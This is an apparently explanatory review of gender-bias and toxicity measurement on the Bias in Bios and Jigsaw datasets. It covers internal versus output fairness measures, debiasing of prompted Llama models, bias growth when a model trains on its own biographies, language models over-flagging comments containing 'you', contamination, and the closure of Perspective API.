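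### Can internal measures replace the TPR gap?

Among models whose last layer had been retrained on the original data, compression was more closely related to sufficiency than to any other output measure, accounting for 57% of the variation between models (r² = 0.567). For the total TPR gap, r² was 0.449. Before retraining, r² was 0.202 for sufficiency and only 0.049 for the total TPR gap. Compression was therefore more useful for predicting which models would become biased again after retraining than for estimating the TPR gaps of the classifiers as first trained.

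Even the stronger relation nearly disappeared when Orgad and Belinkov measured compression on WinoBias while still taking the output measures from Bias in Bios. For sufficiency, r² fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and it was no higher than 0.03 for any of the nine output measures. They conclude that an internal measure should use data close to the model's task. The drop may also reflect a change in what the linear classifier predicts. On the biographies it predicts a person's gender, but on WinoBias, if they followed the earlier study's procedure, it predicts the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation.

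Other studies also found that internal measures are poor substitutes. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of debiasing methods on classifying tweets by sentiment and people by profession. It found no correlation between how well an attacker could recover a protected attribute from the representation and how large the TPR gaps were. The methods included some that hide the attribute and one that deliberately uses it to make fairer predictions, so the results varied enough for a correlation to appear. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that internal measures and measures of task performance do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for noise in the test data and mismatches between the measures.

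*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) compared classifiers on biographies from medical occupations. It found that the classifier with the least gender bias by internal indicators did worse than every other debiased classifier on both measures of fair performance. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that such results should not be surprising, because a model's associations between groups and words can be independent of how well it performs for each group.

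When the two kinds of measure correlate, they may share a common cause. In the study by Steed and colleagues, RoBERTa's preference for "she" or "he" with an occupation had a correlation of 0.43 with the fine-tuned classifier's bias in that occupation. Most of that correlation disappeared once they accounted for the share of women among the biographies used for fine-tuning. The web pages and books a language model first learns from probably link gender and occupation in much the same way as the biographies do, so both measures can reflect that link even if neither bias causes the other.

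## Can the two datasets test language models that answer from a prompt?

Both datasets can test language models that were not trained on them, but the scores depend heavily on how researchers word the prompt and interpret the answer. Prompted models show gender gaps on Bias in Bios, and telling them to be fair has mostly failed to close the gaps. On the Jigsaw comments, language models find far more toxicity than the human raters did, partly because they react to the word "you". Human labels like Jigsaw's will matter more after 31 December 2026, when Perspective API closes and researchers turn to language models to measure toxicity.

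### What changes without training

A trained classifier can learn the link between gender and occupation from the biographies, as Steed and colleagues showed in their random-weights experiment. A prompted model is not trained on them this way, so its TPR gap must come from its earlier training and the prompt. Balancing the dataset's training biographies, one of the better remedies for trained classifiers, therefore has no effect on a prompted model's gap.

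Researchers also have to decide which answers to allow. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) had 16 small language models choose among all 28 occupations, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 47.1% of the time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gave the same model only the correct occupation and one alternative, and it was right 83.4% of the time. Random guessing would score 3.6% on the first test and 50% on the second.

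The two-option test uses likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and records the one with the higher probability. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 2%, "B" 1%, and most of the rest to words that begin an explanation. Likelihood scoring records the answer as A, although a user would probably have received something else. Free-form answers are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to decide whether "doctor" counts as "physician" or "surgeon".

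A model that answers freely can also refuse. If it answers for 80 of 100 female surgeons and gets 72 right, its TPR for women is 90% when researchers drop the refusals and 72% when they count them as misses. Refusals may not be random. When Yue and Vance asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rate Jigsaw comments, it sometimes gave none of the permitted answers, and they left out the 198 discussion threads where this happened. In those threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest of the sample.

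Prompting greatly reduces the resources some experiments need. An and colleagues needed more than 12 million prompts to test 470 first names on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They also measured how feminine each name was in the models' internal representations, but this measure was only weakly related to the occupations the models chose.

### Debiasing prompted Llama models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, asked two open models, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), to predict occupations from a small copy of Bias in Bios. They compared seven debiasing methods, three of which change the prompt. Prefix Prompting tells the model to be fair. Self-Debiasing asks it to explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions before it answers. DDP builds its prompts from a causal diagram of how a social category can influence a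 decision.

Auto-Debias retrains the model, and the other three methods (IG², FBA and BBA) change the activity of selected neurons. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama-3.1 | TPR gap | RMS gap | Accuracy, Llama-3.2 | TPR gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 6.05 | 28.5 | 71.5% | 4.50 | 25.6 |
| Auto-Debias | 72.3% | 6.14 | 28.4 | 71.8% | 4.29 | 27.3 |
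| Prefix Prompting | 73.7% | 7.30 | 28.9 | 70.5% | 5.38 | 30.9 |
| Self-Debiasing | 76.5% | 5.54 | 25.9 | 70.7% | 5.44 | 30.2 |
| DDP | 77.1% | 5.72 | 30.4 | 54.9% | 1.20 | 29.1 |
| IG² | 71.4% | 4.42 | 27.8 | 72.0% | 3.79 | 25.1 |
| FBA | 73.4% | 5.86 | 26.4 | 77.3% | 2.38 | 14.9 |
| BBA | 71.2% | 1.39 | 6.5 | 75.0% | 1.02 | 10.5 |

Prefix Prompting widened both gaps in both models. Self-Debiasing narrowed them in Llama-3.1 but widened them in Llama-3.2. DDP narrowed the TPR gap but widened the RMS gap in both models, and it reduced Llama-3.2's accuracy by more than 16 points. Testing one of these prompts on one model with one measure could therefore suggest either that prompting reduces bias or that it increases it.

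BBA, one of the two methods that Lin and colleagues designed, did best. It works on the neurons that feed the model's last layer, which turns the internal representation into word probabilities. The researchers give the model sentences that differ only in the stated gender and ask which stereotyped word fits, then measure how far its probabilities for those words differ between the genders. Call that difference D. Each neuron j, with normal activation h(j), gets a score for its contribution to D:

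score(j) = h(j) × average slope of D as neuron j rises from 0 to h(j)

BBA then fixes the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. FBA works in the opposite direction, starting from a stereotyped word and scoring neurons by how much they contribute to a confident guess about gender. On a different dataset, the researchers fixed between 10% and 40% of the neurons and found that the strongest interventions reduced bias more but damaged the model's language ability.

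The TPR gap overstates how much BBA helped on Llama-3.2. After BBA, the model was right for 79.4% of women and 70.0% of men, a difference of 9.4 points, up from 6.2 before. The reported TPR gap still fell to 1.02, probably because it is a plain average over occupations, in which gaps favoring women and gaps favoring men cancel out. However, the RMS gap did fall by more than half.

It is also unclear how much of the RMS gap is noise. The small copy has only 2,000 test biographies, so a model that was right about 70% of the time for everyone would still show an RMS gap of roughly 13 points or more by chance. BBA's gap of 6.5 is lower than that, so Lin and colleagues may have tested on more texts or calculated the measure differently. Differences of a point or two between the other methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

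### Training on machine-written biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* uses prompts to track how bias changes when a language model learns from text it wrote itself. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 real biographies, with the same number from each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the next round's training data. In the "continued" versions, it completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the "from examples" versions, it wrote new biographies after seeing three real ones. Some experiments kept training the same model, and others restarted each round from an earlier model.

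After each round, the model chose between two occupations for about 19,600 real biographies. The table gives the RMS gap in percentage points.

| Later training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| From examples, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
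| Continued, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| From examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Repeated training on real biographies (the first row) left the gap roughly unchanged, while every version with machine-written text widened it. The real biographies also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 42.1% to 34.6%, so a loss of knowledge alone does not seem to widen the gap.

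The researchers argue that fairness deteriorates before the model's general abilities do. The first round, shown in the second row, supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Their other evidence, that the model got better at predicting its training text, is weaker because the text in that round was the model's own output, which is easier to predict than human writing.

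In the third row, the gap fell almost back to where it started, but the model had hardly recovered. By round 5 its MMLU score was 24.6%, about what guessing achieves on a four-option exam, and its accuracy on the biographies had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%. Losing accuracy can itself shrink the gap, since a model that guessed every occupation at random would have no gender gap.

The result also depends on which alternative occupation the model is given. For attorneys, the alternative was "paralegal", an occupation with many more women, so gender could serve as a clue. Before any training on biographies, the model recognised male and female attorneys equally well. After the first training on real biographies, it recognised women 20.5 points less often than men, and after five rounds in the second row, 49 points less often. For surgeons, the alternative was "dentist", another mostly male occupation,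 and the gap in that row never exceeded about 5 points. The gap for surgeons was 16.5 points when the original bag-of-words classifier chose among all 28 occupations.

Some results also change sharply between rounds. For people who work as models, the gap in the second row went from 21 points in women's favour in round 4 to 24 points in men's favour in round 5. The general rise in the table is believable because it appears in all four experiments, but small changes between rounds are not. Whether a much larger model would behave the same way remains untested.

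### Language models as toxicity raters

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, tested 30 language models under standardised conditions. This was an advance because developers had previously tested their models on different datasets with different prompts. One task was to say whether a Civil Comments post was toxic, but the scores are for models that are now obsolete. A separate test used Perspective to measure whether the models produced toxic text themselves.

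Later models have often labeled harmless comments as toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) gave GPT-4o harmless comments from several datasets, including 30,000 from Civil Comments, and asked for either a yes-or-no answer or a rating. Comments containing an offensive term were more likely to be false positives, but about half of the false positives contained no such term.

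Yue and Vance gave seven language models the question that the Jigsaw raters had answered, with the same four options and definitions, and compared the answers with the human labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 1.25 million comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a sample of 60,668. The human raters had labelled about 7.6% of comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%.

Among comments that the human majority considered harmless, the false positives rose steeply with the number of second-person words, such as "you" and "your".

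| Rater | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku's flag rate rose just as sharply with the use of "you", from 8.3% to 42.9%, among comments in which no rater had marked any kind of toxicity. This suggests that the rise isn't simply due to people using "you" more in subtly hostile comments that most raters missed. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies from deep within discussions, replacing "you" with third-person words lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Adding "you" to similar replies that had lacked it raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

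This bias can create false findings about online conversation. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply under the human labels. It rises by 0.93 points under Haiku's labels because people deeper in a thread address each other more. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the distortion.

The answer format also affected the distortion. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged only as many as the humans had, the distortion shrank to a third of its size. This version also used Perspective's definition of toxicity, so the format may not account for all of the reduction. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to made the distortion larger.

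Overall agreement with the human labels would not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. A rater catches 80% of the toxic comments, but also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. It would report 12.5% toxicity at the top and 17.9% six levels down, even though the true rate is constant. Its Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) would be 0.58, compared with only 0.31 for Haiku's ratings.

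"You" is not an identity term, so the subgroup measures designed for the Jigsaw dataset would not detect this bias. The UNMASK search had already found that BERT relied on "you" when classifying these comments. Yue and Vance's experiments do not show whether the newer models also penalise harmless comments for mentioning gay people or Muslims.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

Both datasets have been public for years, so language models may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Even a model that was never trained on Bias in Bios itself may have been trained on the same biographies, because they come from Common Crawl, a standard source of training text. The original pages still include the first sentence with the job title, so a model that memorized a page could give the title without inferring it from the person's degree or experience.

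Memorizing biographies from the training data could widen or narrow a model's TPR gap. If well-known people's biographies appear on many web pages, the model is more likely to have memorized them, and the gap would partly reflect who is famous in each occupation. The news sites that carried the Jigsaw comments did not publish the raters' votes, so a model could learn those votes only from a copy of the dataset.

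*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes several ways to look for contamination without access to the training data. Researchers can check whether a model completes a test example word for word, whether it assigns high probability to even the rarest words in the example, or whether it assigns higher probability to the dataset in its original order than in a shuffled one. The paper notes that such methods have not detected contamination accurately, and instead searches the training data for matches, which is possible only when the developer makes that data available.

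Nobody seems to have published a measurement of contamination for the Jigsaw dataset, and the prompted studies of Bias in Bios above do not report one. The models were probably not just reciting labels, since Llama-3.1 got more than a quarter of the biographies wrong and Haiku often disagreed with the Jigsaw raters. But partial memory could still help on some examples. New biographies would make a cleaner test if people wrote them without a language model.

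Another option is to avoid fixed texts. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers without specifying their gender. Each stage of training after the base model made it more likely to write about a woman, and the final odds were 3.14 times as high as at the start. Except in heavily male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than US employment figures would predict. A TPR gap can't detect this, because every biography in Bias in Bios already has a gender. The stories don't need individual human labels, but another language model has to identify each character's gender. That model was right 90.5% of the time on stories with a known gender.

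### What happens when Perspective closes?

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and is offering no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Researchers had come to depend on the Perspective API. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques, and the team sorted the rest by how those papers used the API.

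| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other toxicity or hate-speech detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter the training data of language models | 29 |

In the last three uses, which account for 140 papers, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its errors affected the findings. Those errors could also reinforce one another. If Perspective wrongly flags African-American English, filtering with it removes text in that dialect from a model's training data, and grading the trained model with Perspective won't reveal the loss.

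Jigsaw also retrained the service without giving users a way to keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to provoke toxic output, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Rescoring the output of 37 models in HELM changed their ranking. Even before the rescoring, HELM's scores were not comparable with most others. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that HELM generated five continuations of each prompt instead of the usual 25, and used Perspective's score for the first part of a text instead of the whole.

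Fixed human labels avoid this problem. The Jigsaw dataset's labels will be the same in ten years, so researchers can use them to compare Perspective's successors and to find faults like the one with "you". Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but advise using these only for comparison with earlier work.

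Perspective became popular because it scored any new text immediately, for free, in 18 languages. The Jigsaw dataset can't do this on its own. It contains only English comments from 2015 to 2017, so it has no examples of more recent slurs or coded language. A classifier trained on it can score new text, as the widely used open tool Detoxify, trained on Jigsaw's competition data, already does. But Detoxify learned what counts as toxic from Jigsaw's labels, so testing it against those labels would mostly measure how closely it reproduces them.

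Yue and Vance designed a method that combines a language model with a small number of new human labels to measure trends across many comments. The model's scores help to choose which comments people should label, and the human labels then correct the model's estimate. The method is not meant for deciding whether to delete a particular comment. They tested it on datasets with complete human labels, including Civil Comments, by hiding most of the labels and checking the estimates against them. About a thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise in toxicity.
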